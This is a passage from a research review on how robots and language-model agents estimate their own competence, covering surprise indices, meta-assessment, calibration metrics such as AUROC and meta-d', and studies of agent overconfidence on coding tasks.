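In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023), the robot reassesses its competency only when it observes something that was unlikely under its model. Before setting off, it simulates the task and stores what it expects to observe at each time step. During the task, it compares each observation with the stored prediction using a *surprise index*. The index is the total probability of everything less likely than what the robot observed, so a lower index means a bigger surprise.

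For example, a robot might expect to see the following number of craters at a certain point:

| Craters in view | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

If the robot sees one crater, only four and five were less likely, so the index is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10. If it sees four, only five was less likely, so the index is 0.03. Conlon and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05, so four craters would trigger a full reassessment and one would not. In a reassessment, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its current position, reports its new confidence and stores a new set of predictions.

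The trials used a simulated world of 50 by 50 squares, where a robot had to deliver cargo to one of three destinations. Hitting too many craters broke the robot, and dust made its movements less predictable. The robot could see obstacles up to ten squares away. One group of robots chose a destination at random, another chose the one with the highest confidence at the start, and a third did the same but also reassessed after surprises and could change its destination. Each group made 100 attempts in a world where the obstacles stayed put and 100 in a world where they moved at the tenth time step without the robot's knowledge.

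In the unchanging world, both kinds of self-assessment produced significantly more deliveries than random choice, with no difference between them. When the obstacles moved, robots that reassessed did significantly better than both of the others.

The trial is good evidence that an old forecast can be worse than a new one, but the comparison somewhat favours the method. Robots that assessed themselves only at the start also had to keep their first destination, so some of the benefit may have come from being free to change course. The trial didn't include a more demanding baseline, such as a robot that reassessed at regular intervals and could also change course, so it can't show how much computation the surprise trigger avoided or whether the trigger missed anything.

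In a second experiment, Conlon and colleagues fixed the destination and either added obstacles and then removed them, or did the reverse. Over 100 runs of each order, the robot's confidence fell when they added obstacles and rose when they removed them. Neither experiment tested calibration.

### Tracking whether the robot's assumptions hold

*Assumption-alignment tracking* instead checks the assumptions on which the robot's decision algorithm depends. A robot that steers by an overhead camera might depend on the picture being undistorted and its wheels turning at the expected speed. Its designers list these assumptions and write a small program, called a checker, to test each one as the robot works. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) describes how to convert the checkers' readings into a probability of success.

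The robot's planner first estimates how much longer the task should take if every assumption holds. The robot then looks through its records for moments when the checkers gave similar readings, and sees how far the remaining time on those occasions exceeded the plan:

predicted total time = time used so far + planned remaining time × η

The multiplier η is 1 when things go to plan and 2 when the rest of the task takes twice as long. Because η varies across past cases, the robot gets a range of predicted times.

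Suppose a robot has 60 seconds to reach its charger. It has used 20, and its planner estimates that the rest of the trip will take 25. The five most similar cases in its records had multipliers of 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.4. Applying these to the 25-second estimate gives total times of 45, 50, 57.5, 65 and 80 seconds. Three of the five are within the limit, so if each case counts equally, the robot's chance of success is 60%.

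Israelsen and colleagues object that designers can't list every assumption behind a complicated robot, and that checking them all could take more computing than the task itself. They add that a broken assumption doesn't always lead to failure, since the truck might still succeed if the gang's motorcycles broke down. The multiplier partly answers this last objection, because a distorted picture that rarely slowed the robot in the past will hardly change the estimate. The objection about unlisted assumptions is more serious, because records can't help with something the checkers never measured.

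### A second model that judges the first

Cao and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether the first model's assessment of success or failure would be correct, a method they call *meta-assessment*. Its four inputs are how closely the current readings resemble those in the first model's training data, how certain the first model is, how much of the predicted total cost the robot has already incurred, and how much of the task it has completed.

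They tested it on two tasks. In one, a simulated robot had to avoid obstacles and reach a charger before a deadline, sometimes with a noisy or distorted camera, a tendency to veer, or an altered speed. In the other, a real Sawyer robot arm had to arrange nine coloured blocks on a table, sometimes with a failing camera. The test data contained 31,486 samples from navigation and 5,612 from the arm. The samples were snapshots taken during runs, so there were far fewer runs than samples.

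The baselines included a version of the first model also trained on the second model's data, to test whether the benefit came only from having more examples. The table gives each model's discrimination (AUROC) and calibration error.

| | Navigation: AUROC | Navigation: calibration error | Sawyer arm: AUROC | Sawyer arm: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
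| First model with extra data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Second model | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

Cao and colleagues present the second model's AUROC as an improvement on the first model's, but the two figures measure different things. The first measures how well a model separates tasks that will succeed from tasks that will fail, while the second measures how well a model separates the first model's correct verdicts from its mistaken ones. The figure of 0.948 for the arm means that the second model is very good at detecting when the first is wrong, which is useful, but it is not an AUROC for predicting the arm's success. Achieving that figure for success prediction would require combining the two models, which Cao and colleagues leave to future work.

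For navigation, the simplest way to separate successes from failures was to give the first model more data, which raised its AUROC to 0.985, though its probabilities could still have been more accurate. Two standard correction methods, Platt calibration and isotonic regression, adjusted the first model's probabilities to fit observed success rates and cut the navigation error to 0.7% and 1.3%, respectively. They barely changed the AUROC because they keep the predictions in essentially the same order. Someone who needs only a trustworthy probability for the navigation task could therefore use Platt calibration without the second model.

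The case for a second model is stronger for the arm, where extra data helped the first model less and left it with a calibration error of 17.1%. Removing the first model's certainty from the second model's inputs lowered the second model's AUROC for the arm only from 0.948 to 0.941, so the other three features, which cover familiarity and progress, accounted for nearly all of its performance. This makes sense if the first model's certainty was unreliable, as its large calibration error suggests.

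The approach requires a second set of training data, a cost function whose value accumulates during the task, and a measure of how much of the task is complete. Completion is easy to measure when the robot is swapping blocks, but much harder when it is searching a collapsed building.

### Using the estimate to choose what to do

Conlon and colleagues' robot used its confidence to choose a destination, so its self-assessment counts as metacognition. In 2024, Valiente and Pilly introduced MUSE (Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments), an early attempt to use self-assessment to guide decisions on tasks unlike those in an agent's training. The agent learns to predict how well it will do, uses the prediction to select a strategy, and repeats the cycle as it works. They built one version around a learned model of the world and another around a language model, and reported that their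 agents solved unfamiliar tasks more effectively than comparison agents. This improvement doesn't show that the predictions were accurate, because trying several strategies can help even an agent that predicts badly.

Israelsen and colleagues describe systems by Basich, Svegliato and others that learn from experience and human feedback how much to do on their own in different conditions and when to involve a person. These systems improve performance on one particular task, but they were not designed to report what they can do across many tasks. Israelsen and colleagues also describe an early study that used the expected-outcome factor to focus the training of simulated lunar rovers. The approach showed promise, but it depended on an accurate model of the terrain, and a real rover that slid into a crater while learning might be unable to continue.

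### Scores that would help someone decide

AUROC and calibration error measure the quality of a robot's estimates of its own proficiency. An owner also wants to know what happens when the robot acts on those estimates, and several of the metrics that Norton and colleagues catalogue would help measure that.

An *accuracy-rejection curve* plots how often a robot succeeds on the tasks it accepts against the share of tasks it turns down. Suppose the truck is offered 100 deliveries:

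| Deliveries refused | Deliveries attempted | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 20 | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 90% |

If the truck's confidence were unrelated to whether it succeeded, its success rate would stay near 60% however many deliveries it refused. The curve also shows that by refusing 50 deliveries, the truck avoids 35 failures but gives up 15 successes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a capture is, which the owner can judge better than the truck.

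Comparing predicted with actual completion time would be a good test of assumption-alignment tracking. A robot that predicts it will finish in 58 seconds and finishes in 20 has correctly predicted that it would beat a one-minute deadline, so a score based only on success would miss a large error in its model. Taking longer than predicted is worse for a person waiting for the robot. Averaging the difference between predicted and actual times over many runs would reveal a consistent bias in either direction.

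A high count of *interventions* isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a robot that assesses its limits accurately may ask for help often. Norton and colleagues distinguish requests by the robot from occasions when a person steps in, and suggest that in safety-critical work a high share of the second kind points to poor performance. The most informative cases for evaluating self-assessment are those in which a person had to take over while the robot was still reporting high confidence.

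A *performance envelope* is the range of acceptable performance for a robot, which may be based on its earlier runs. A breach occurs whenever the robot's performance leaves that range, and the number of breaches measures how well the robot works. To test its self-assessment, engineers would also need to record whether its confidence fell before each breach, and how long before. Norton and colleagues call the gap between predicting a failure and the failure *forecasting time*. An alarm one second before a collision may be accurate but leave nobody time to act. They caution that experiments have not yet robustly validated some of the metrics in their catalogue, so these are better treated as sensible candidates than as established standards.

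### What if the world model is wrong?

The main objection to these methods is that a robot will misjudge its own proficiency if its model of the world is wrong. This objection is strong for estimates made before the task. If the truck's model has the gang chasing it when the gang is really waiting in ambush, the truck may succeed in 900 of 1,000 simulated runs and report high confidence. Simulating a million runs would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error. Solver quality offers no protection, because the truck's planner and the trusted one use the same model and can match perfectly even when that model is wrong.

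Israelsen and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that the factors provide some checks on each other, since people should trust the expected outcome only if solver quality is good, and trust both only if the model is valid. But model validity, the most important check here, is also among the least developed, because it is one of the three factors without a general formula.

The surprise index is a partial substitute, and Israelsen and colleagues treat it as a version of the model-validity factor. It can detect a wrong model when the error affects something the robot is observing. Conlon and colleagues' trial was a favourable case because the robot's internal model was a copy of the simulated world, with the same rules of movement, and lacked only the new obstacles, which the robot's sensors could see. If the map had been right but craters had done twice as much damage as the model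 assumed, the robot would have seen the expected number of craters and had no reason to reassess. Even when a surprise does trigger a reassessment, the robot runs its new simulations with the same rules, so an updated map will improve the estimate but any error in the rules will remain.

Assumption-alignment tracking is less vulnerable to delays with unmodelled causes, because it learns from real runs how far the robot falls behind its plan. It can account for the delay from a bad camera, provided that past runs included this fault. It also counts the time already used, so an unexpected delay will eventually lower the estimate whatever the cause. However, it can miss a fault that no checker covers. If a soft tyre leaves every reading normal, the method will predict from past runs that the rest of the journey should go normally too.

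A second model may not detect this either. It can recognise readings unlike anything in the training data, but the soft tyre produces familiar readings, which make the second model more likely to accept the first model's mistake. The Sawyer trial shows that the second model can judge predictions about a fault that was in the training data, but it doesn't test the method on new faults. The only fault listed for the arm was camera failure, and there were only 3,734 normal samples in total, so the 5,827 samples used to train the first model and the 5,612 used for testing must both have included camera failures.

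The monitoring methods therefore answer the objection only for errors that show up in what they measure. Israelsen and colleagues concede that a robot can at best detect what its designers built it to look for, so they want outside checks against real performance. They point to a research programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which asked developers to measure whether an agent's self-assessment covers everything that affects its competence, gets each influence's effect right, and accurately predicts its level of performance, and whether the agent then maintains the level described. A direct test of the objection would introduce a fault that appears in neither the training data nor the list of assumptions, and record whether the robot's confidence falls before it fails.

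## Question tests of whether language models know when they are right

A language model answering a trivia question has no explicit model of the task that it could simulate, as a robot might, to work out its chance of success. Researchers instead get a confidence value from the language model, ask it many questions with known answers, and check whether its confidence is higher when it is right. They have four common ways to get the value:

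- *Token probabilities.* A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B can serve as the confidence in answer B. For a free-text answer, researchers often average the logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens.
- *Stated confidence.* The researcher asks the model how likely it is to be right, usually as a percentage.
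- *Agreement.* The researcher asks the same question many times, with some randomness switched on, and counts how often the same answer comes back.
- *A trained probe.* A probe is a small statistical model that reads the language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the question) and predicts whether the answer will be right. Training it requires a set of graded answers.

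Stated confidence and agreement need only the model's replies, so they work even when a company doesn't release probabilities or activations. Token probabilities give finer distinctions but depend partly on wording. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes their average over an answer as a measure of fluency, so a correct answer could score lower if it is awkwardly phrased.

### P(True) and P(IK)

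Much of the later work builds on experiments at Anthropic by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if it could see the options with letters beside them. Without the letters, probability would be split between two right answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

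For open questions, "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" had the model propose an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true. The probability the model gave to "True" is called *P(True)*. P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, though the models tended to find their own answers plausible. A model judged its answer better when it was first shown several of its other attempts at the question.

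Kadavath and colleagues trained the model to predict *P(IK)*, the probability that "I know", before it answers a question. The target was the share of its sampled answers that would be correct, so if 12 out of 30 were right, the ideal P(IK) would be 0.4. The prediction rose when they supplied a document containing the answer, or a useful hint for a maths problem, although they had trained the model only on questions without such help.

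They also raised the objection that P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is in general. To test this, they compared two models of roughly equal ability that were trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. This is some evidence of privileged access, but the advantage was small, so general difficulty may explain much of what P(IK) measures.

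### What a stated percentage tracks

Chatbot users are more likely to see a stated percentage than a token probability, but later tests found that the stated percentage is often a worse guide to whether an answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared the two on multiple-choice questions, using four models that answered without a reasoning step. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated percentages.

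Kumaran then tested what else the percentages might reflect. After a model had answered and rated its confidence, Kumaran showed it the answer again and had it choose between giving that answer to a user and saying "I don't know". The earlier prompts had not mentioned this choice. The percentages predicted the choice better than they predicted correctness, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.20. For token probabilities, the difference was about 0.02.

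That difference could arise even if the ratings contained only information about correctness, because a model that withholds every answer it rates below 70% has ratings that predict its choices perfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but was close to chance at predicting whether the answer was right. In four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, stated confidence also predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness. A user who reads "95%" therefore learns more about whether the model will stand by its answer than about whether the answer is correct.

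### Correcting for easy questions

A model may get a high AUROC mostly because the questions are easy, since fewer of its right answers are then lucky guesses. Psychologists correct for this using *meta-d'*, which compares a subject's confidence ratings with those of an ideal observer.

The calculation starts from *d'*, a measure of skill at the task itself. Suppose a model has to label 1,000 sentences, half of them positive in tone and half negative. It labels 84% of the positive sentences as positive (the hit rate), and also 16% of the negative ones (the false-alarm rate). The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so:

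d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 1 − (−1) = 2

The model has 840 right answers and 160 wrong ones. Say it gives high confidence to 500 of the right ones. An ideal observer with the same skill, whose confidence used all the evidence behind its answers, would also give high confidence to about 23 of the wrong ones. The model gives it to 50. An ideal observer with ratings that poor would have a d' of only about 1.2, and this is the model's meta-d'. Dividing it by d' gives the *M-ratio*:

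M-ratio = meta-d' / d' = 1.2 / 2 = 0.6

A ratio of 1 would mean that the confidence ratings used all the available evidence.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium, with at least 10,000 sentences per task. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether somebody had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. DeepSeek's results show the problem with AUROC:

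| DeepSeek's task | d' | meta-d' | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Speech or writing | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

DeepSeek's AUROC is high on the first task and barely better than chance on the last. Its M-ratio hardly changes, so most of the drop in AUROC comes from the task getting harder. AUROC is still useful for estimating how many of DeepSeek's errors its ratings will catch on the missing-word task, but the drop is poor evidence that DeepSeek has lost insight into itself.

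All nine M-ratios fell between 0.65 and 0.90, with GPT-5 between 0.83 and 0.87. In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two possible answers carried a high risk. On every task, GPT-5 became less likely to give that answer, as did the other two models in most cases. Skill usually stayed about the same, as one would expect if the models had mainly changed their answers when the two options seemed about equally likely.

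### Objections to using meta-d' on language models

Meta-d' assumes that the evidence for each of two possible answers follows a bell curve, and the standard version also assumes that the curves are equally wide. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge that these assumptions may fail. They also acknowledge that recent work has challenged the belief that the M-ratio does not depend on skill or on a general tendency toward high confidence.

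A bigger problem is that most questions people ask language models don't have just two possible answers. Cacioli originally calculated M-ratios for open trivia questions by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives, but later withdrew the ratios. This relabelling derives both d' and meta-d' from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 almost regardless of how well confidence tracks correctness. Servajean and Servajean are more willing to allow the relabelling in practice, but agree it may break the method's assumptions. Cacioli's objection seems decisive for open questions where confidence is the only graded signal.

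Cacioli's replacement measures how much the confidence value reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is correct:

metacognitive information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the uncertainty about correctness before seeing the confidence, and I is how much seeing it reduces that uncertainty. The result is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it fully determines whether the answer is correct. With token probabilities as the confidence, four small models scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on trivia. The new measure ranked them in the same order as AUROC. It corrects for the overall share of right answers but not for how many were lucky guesses.

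The scores did predict how much each model would gain from answering selectively. When Cacioli kept only the more confident half of each model's answers, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for the base version of Llama 3, whose confidence was the most informative, and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma 2, whose confidence was the least informative. Gemma gained less but was still more accurate, so many users would reasonably prefer it.

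Like AUROC, neither the M-ratio nor metacognitive information can establish privileged access.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Training can make a model's confidence much more accurate. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) investigated what models learn from this training, using ten small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The models answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, without a reasoning step.

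Yax and colleagues define a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the correct option. They also measure its *output consistency*, which is how concentrated its probabilities are on one option, whether or not that option is right:

consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M

Here M is the number of options and H(p) = −Σ p log p is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. Suppose the question is the capital of Australia, with Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth as the options:

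| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that knows | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Model that guesses | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Model that is reliably wrong | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Consistency is a good proxy for accuracy when a model either has learned the answer or is guessing. It fails when a model repeats the same wrong answer, because a model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia is as consistent as one that answers correctly every time.

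For each dataset, Yax and colleagues added a probe at the end of the model, along with a small set of adjustable parameters, and trained both to predict accuracy before the model answered. They tested on whole topics left out of training, such as eyes, skin and physiology for the medical questions.

Before training, the models' stated percentages had almost no correlation with accuracy on the test topics (r = 0.04). The trained probes reached 0.73, and every model improved on every dataset. A correlation of 0.73 still accounts for only about half the variation in accuracy, and it doesn't show that the probabilities are calibrated. The 0.04 comes from asking the model and the 0.73 from reading its activations, so some of the gain may come from the change of method rather than from training. Training a probe on an otherwise unchanged model would help separate the two effects.

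On the medical test, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.81 with accuracy but 0.94 with consistency. Its confidence formed a U shape when plotted against its accuracy, with high confidence on questions it nearly always got right, lower confidence where its answers varied, and high confidence again on many questions it nearly always got wrong. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance level, although its accuracy was much lower than that on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option.

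Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with the same model's confidence correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues attribute this to how similar the arithmetic questions were. The test topic was easy multiplication, and the training topics included easy addition and harder multiplication. When they gave the arithmetic-trained models medical or academic questions, confidence again followed consistency. Across all test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy (r = 0.49).

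One possible explanation is that the probe was just reading the answer probabilities, which the model computes from the same final activations. To check, Yax and colleagues retrained everything with the probe halfway through the network. The probe's correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, but its confidence still followed consistency on the medical and academic questions. On arithmetic, its confidence had followed accuracy more closely than consistency, but most of that difference disappeared.

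They compare the tracking of accuracy to "third-person" knowledge, since an outsider could also learn from past results which topics a model is bad at. They call the tracking of consistency "first-person" because it reflects the spread of the model's own beliefs. This knowledge isn't strictly privileged, though, since anyone who can see the answer probabilities can calculate the model's consistency.

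People most need a warning when a model is confidently wrong, and on unfamiliar topics this training did little to provide one. Yax and colleagues suggest that the model may have no internal sign of these errors, because it can absorb a false belief from its training text as firmly as a true one. Their evidence comes from small models answering multiple-choice questions, so their explanation may not hold for larger models or free-text answers. A reasoning step might also expose some of these errors, for instance by leading the model to recall something that contradicts its first answer.

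### Does self-knowledge carry over between subjects?

Kadavath and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2022. A model trained to predict P(IK) on trivia could partly tell which arithmetic, coding and story-completion questions it would get right, but its probabilities on those questions were poorly calibrated. This would be expected if the model had learned something like consistency, which can be assessed for any question, though how often consistent answers are right varies by subject. For example, a model might be right 90% of the time when it is consistent about trivia but 60% of the time when it is consistent about medicine.

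Evidence is mixed on whether models without special training can judge their own answers equally well across tasks. GPT-5 and DeepSeek had similar M-ratios on all three of Servajean and Servajean's tasks, while Mistral's fell from 0.90 on classifying sentences as positive or negative to 0.69 on missing words. All three tasks involve classifying short texts, so they are a narrow test of generality.

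Cacioli found larger differences between trivia topics. All four models' confidence was least informative on science and technology, where Gemma 2 scored 0.08, compared with 0.28 on popular culture. But the measure doesn't correct for difficulty, so the science scores may be lower only because those questions produced more lucky guesses. Liu and colleagues treat the quality of self-assessment as specific to each domain, partly based on an earlier version of Cacioli's paper that used the since-withdrawn M-ratios. They know of no work testing whether a single mechanism serves every domain. For now, a developer who has checked a model's confidence on law questions has little reason to assume it will be equally informative on medical ones.

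### Why studies disagree

Liu and colleagues also collect conflicting results on leading commercial models. Cash and colleagues found the models mostly overconfident and bad at revising their confidence based on how they had just done. Pavlovic and colleagues found models underconfident on a coaching task. Prasad and Nguyen found that models on both sides of a debate reported high confidence, even though only one side could win. Yet on some tasks, such as predicting American football results, models were better than people at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

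Some of the conflict comes from sample size. Several comparisons with people used fewer than 50 examples. With 50 questions, half of them answered correctly, an AUROC of 0.70 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.15, so the true value could be near 0.55, which is nearly useless, or near 0.85, which is very good. Servajean and Servajean's margins were around 0.01.

The way a study obtains a model's confidence also matters, including the rating scale it uses. Liu and colleagues describe experiments by Dai in which over 75% of the ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on three numbers. Asking for a rating from 0 to 20 instead made the ratings consistently more informative, including for GPT-5.2. A study that used the 0 to 100 scale would have underrated the same models.

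Question difficulty affects overconfidence as well as AUROC. Small models are overconfident on most tasks, but larger ones are overconfident mainly on hard tasks, so a researcher who picks easy questions may find no overconfidence in a large model. Sha and colleagues found that long chains of reasoning improved models' answers but made their self-assessment worse, though they tested only puzzles that involve manipulating digits.

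After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further, often by rewarding replies that people rate highly. This extra training can distort the model's probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that such models looked miscalibrated, but that a single adjustment to the spread of the probabilities corrected much of the problem on several tests. The damage may be harder to undo in some subjects. In Cacioli's data, the base version of Llama 3 scored 0.26 for metacognitive information on science and technology, and the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.14. The two versions scored almost the same on arts and literature. This comparison covers only one pair of small models, so it can't show that such training generally harms confidence about science.

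How answers are graded can reverse a result. Cacioli first reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence, without exception across the four models. But the automatic grader was rejecting correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences, and it missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After Cacioli corrected the grading, Mistral dropped from first place to third, and the relationship between accuracy and informative confidence disappeared on a second set of questions. The new grader is better, but a human check found that 18.4% of the answers it rejected were correct.

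## Agents estimating their success before, during and after a task

A language model can have all the information it needs to fix a bug and still fail because it edits the wrong file, misreads an error message or stops too early. An estimate of an agent's success therefore has to cover its whole sequence of actions.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, call this estimate P(IS), the probability that "I succeed", by analogy with P(IK), which concerns a single answer. They define it as:

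P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t, given information I)

An agent estimating its success might see only a description of the task, or it might also see a half-finished attempt or the finished code. One agent can do the work while another makes the estimate, provided both run on the same model.

P(IS) is harder to estimate than confidence in one answer, partly because small errors in the estimate for each step compound. If a task requires 20 independent steps, an agent with a 98% chance of getting each one right will succeed 67% of the time, while an agent with a 95% chance will succeed only 36% of the time. An agent that can't tell 98% from 95% may therefore badly misjudge its chance of completing the task. Real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, so this calculation is too pessimistic, but then the estimate has to include the chance of recovery. Success also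 depends on things the agent can't observe in advance, such as what a website contains or what a hidden test checks.

### Before starting

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. After a warning that failure could be very costly, each model read a task and estimated its chance of success as a percentage, without solving it. In a separate session, the model wrote the code and automated tests graded it. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the problem before making its prediction.

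Every model in the study overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, so models that program better don't necessarily predict their success better. The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from autumn 2025.

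### When failure costs money

Barkan and colleagues then tested whether models would turn down work they were likely to get wrong. They offered each model a series of nine contracts, each of which paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. The model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told the result. All earlier contracts remained in its context.

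The contracts came from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with small changes for the two newest models. The researchers used every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, which gives 2⁹ = 512 sequences. Half of all contracts were therefore solvable, and the average profit on each was:

profit = $0.50 × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

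A model that accepts everything earns nothing, and so does one that declines everything. Perfect choices would earn 50 cents per contract.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate as failures accumulated, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profit rose, although its AUROC did not. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, mostly by declining more contracts. Declining more can raise profit even if a model gets no better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. For example, a model with an AUROC of about 0.7 might accept 98% of solvable contracts and 90% of unsolvable ones, and earn 4 cents per contract. If it accepted only when more confident, those rates might fall to 65% and 35%, and it might earn 15 cents per contract.

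The models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates, but they earned too little because the estimates were too high. Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance of success on a task that earns $1 if it succeeds and loses $1 if it fails. Its expected gain under that estimate is $0.80 − $0.20 = $0.60, so it accepts. If its real chance is 40%, the expected result is $0.40 − $0.60 = −$0.20, a loss of 20 cents on average.

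To test for rationality, Barkan and colleagues looked for a confidence threshold above which each model accepted and below which it declined, allowing the threshold to vary with the model's winnings so far. Nearly all decisions fitted such a threshold. The threshold also reveals how heavily a model weighs losses, because at exactly that confidence p it should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

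p × u(+1) + (1 − p) × u(−1) = u(0)

Here u is the value the model's choices imply for gaining a dollar, losing a dollar or breaking even. If u(0) is 0 and u(+1) is 1, a threshold of 0.75 makes u(−1) equal to −3, so a loss counts three times as much as a gain. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, which explains why a small drop in Sonnet 3.5's confidence led it to take far fewer contracts.

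This standard of rationality is lenient, because a model can meet it with any degree of caution that it applies consistently. The models were told to maximise profit, which calls for a threshold of 50%. Their extra caution probably helped by offsetting some of their overconfidence. The contracts also don't test for privileged access, because the same tasks were solvable for every model.

### While the work is under way

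Barkan and colleagues expected a model's estimates of its success to improve as it became familiar with a task. They gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and estimated its chance of success after each one.

The estimates mostly did not improve. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination rose early on and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Several of them recovered when asked to reflect on their submitted work. Models that reasoned before acting, including GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, did no better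 than the others.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning its tasks have leaked into training data. If the models in the experiment had seen some of the solutions, their success rates would have overstated their real skill, which would tend to hide overconfidence.

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell as a task progressed. They had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection in which the average fix changes 107 lines across about four files. When an attempt was 25%, 50% and 75% complete, a second agent running the same model read the work so far and estimated the chance of success.

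Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, and GPT's from 67% to 63% to 47%. Kaddour and colleagues call this drop "cold feet", and it gave almost no indication of whether an attempt would succeed. At every stage, average confidence in attempts that would succeed was within five points of confidence in those that would fail. Claude's confidence fell slightly further on the successes (46 points) than on the failures (38 points). A rule that stopped work when confidence dropped would therefore have been about as likely to end a successful attempt as a failing one.

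Calibration error is misleading here. Claude's improved from 0.31 to 0.19 by the halfway point, but only because its average estimate was passing close to its actual success rate of 27% as it fell. Its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52 over the same period. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, though its estimates were still 45 percentage points too high near the end.

The two studies may differ on the direction of confidence because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer and told it to consider signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed, so the cause is uncertain.

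Estimates made midway are poor partly because agents change their plans. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6 and two versions of Qwen3.5, on questions that mostly required long web searches. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 when the agent finished, but no measure exceeded 0.60 at the halfway point. On one set of questions, the agents abandoned their line of search in at least 87% of attempts, and an average of 8.5 times per attempt, so an agent halfway through may be reporting its confidence in a search it is about to drop.

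Estimates made midway were better on command-line tasks, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 for three of these models. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands leave lasting changes, which make it harder to start afresh. In support of this, they found that agents changed direction less often on these tasks.

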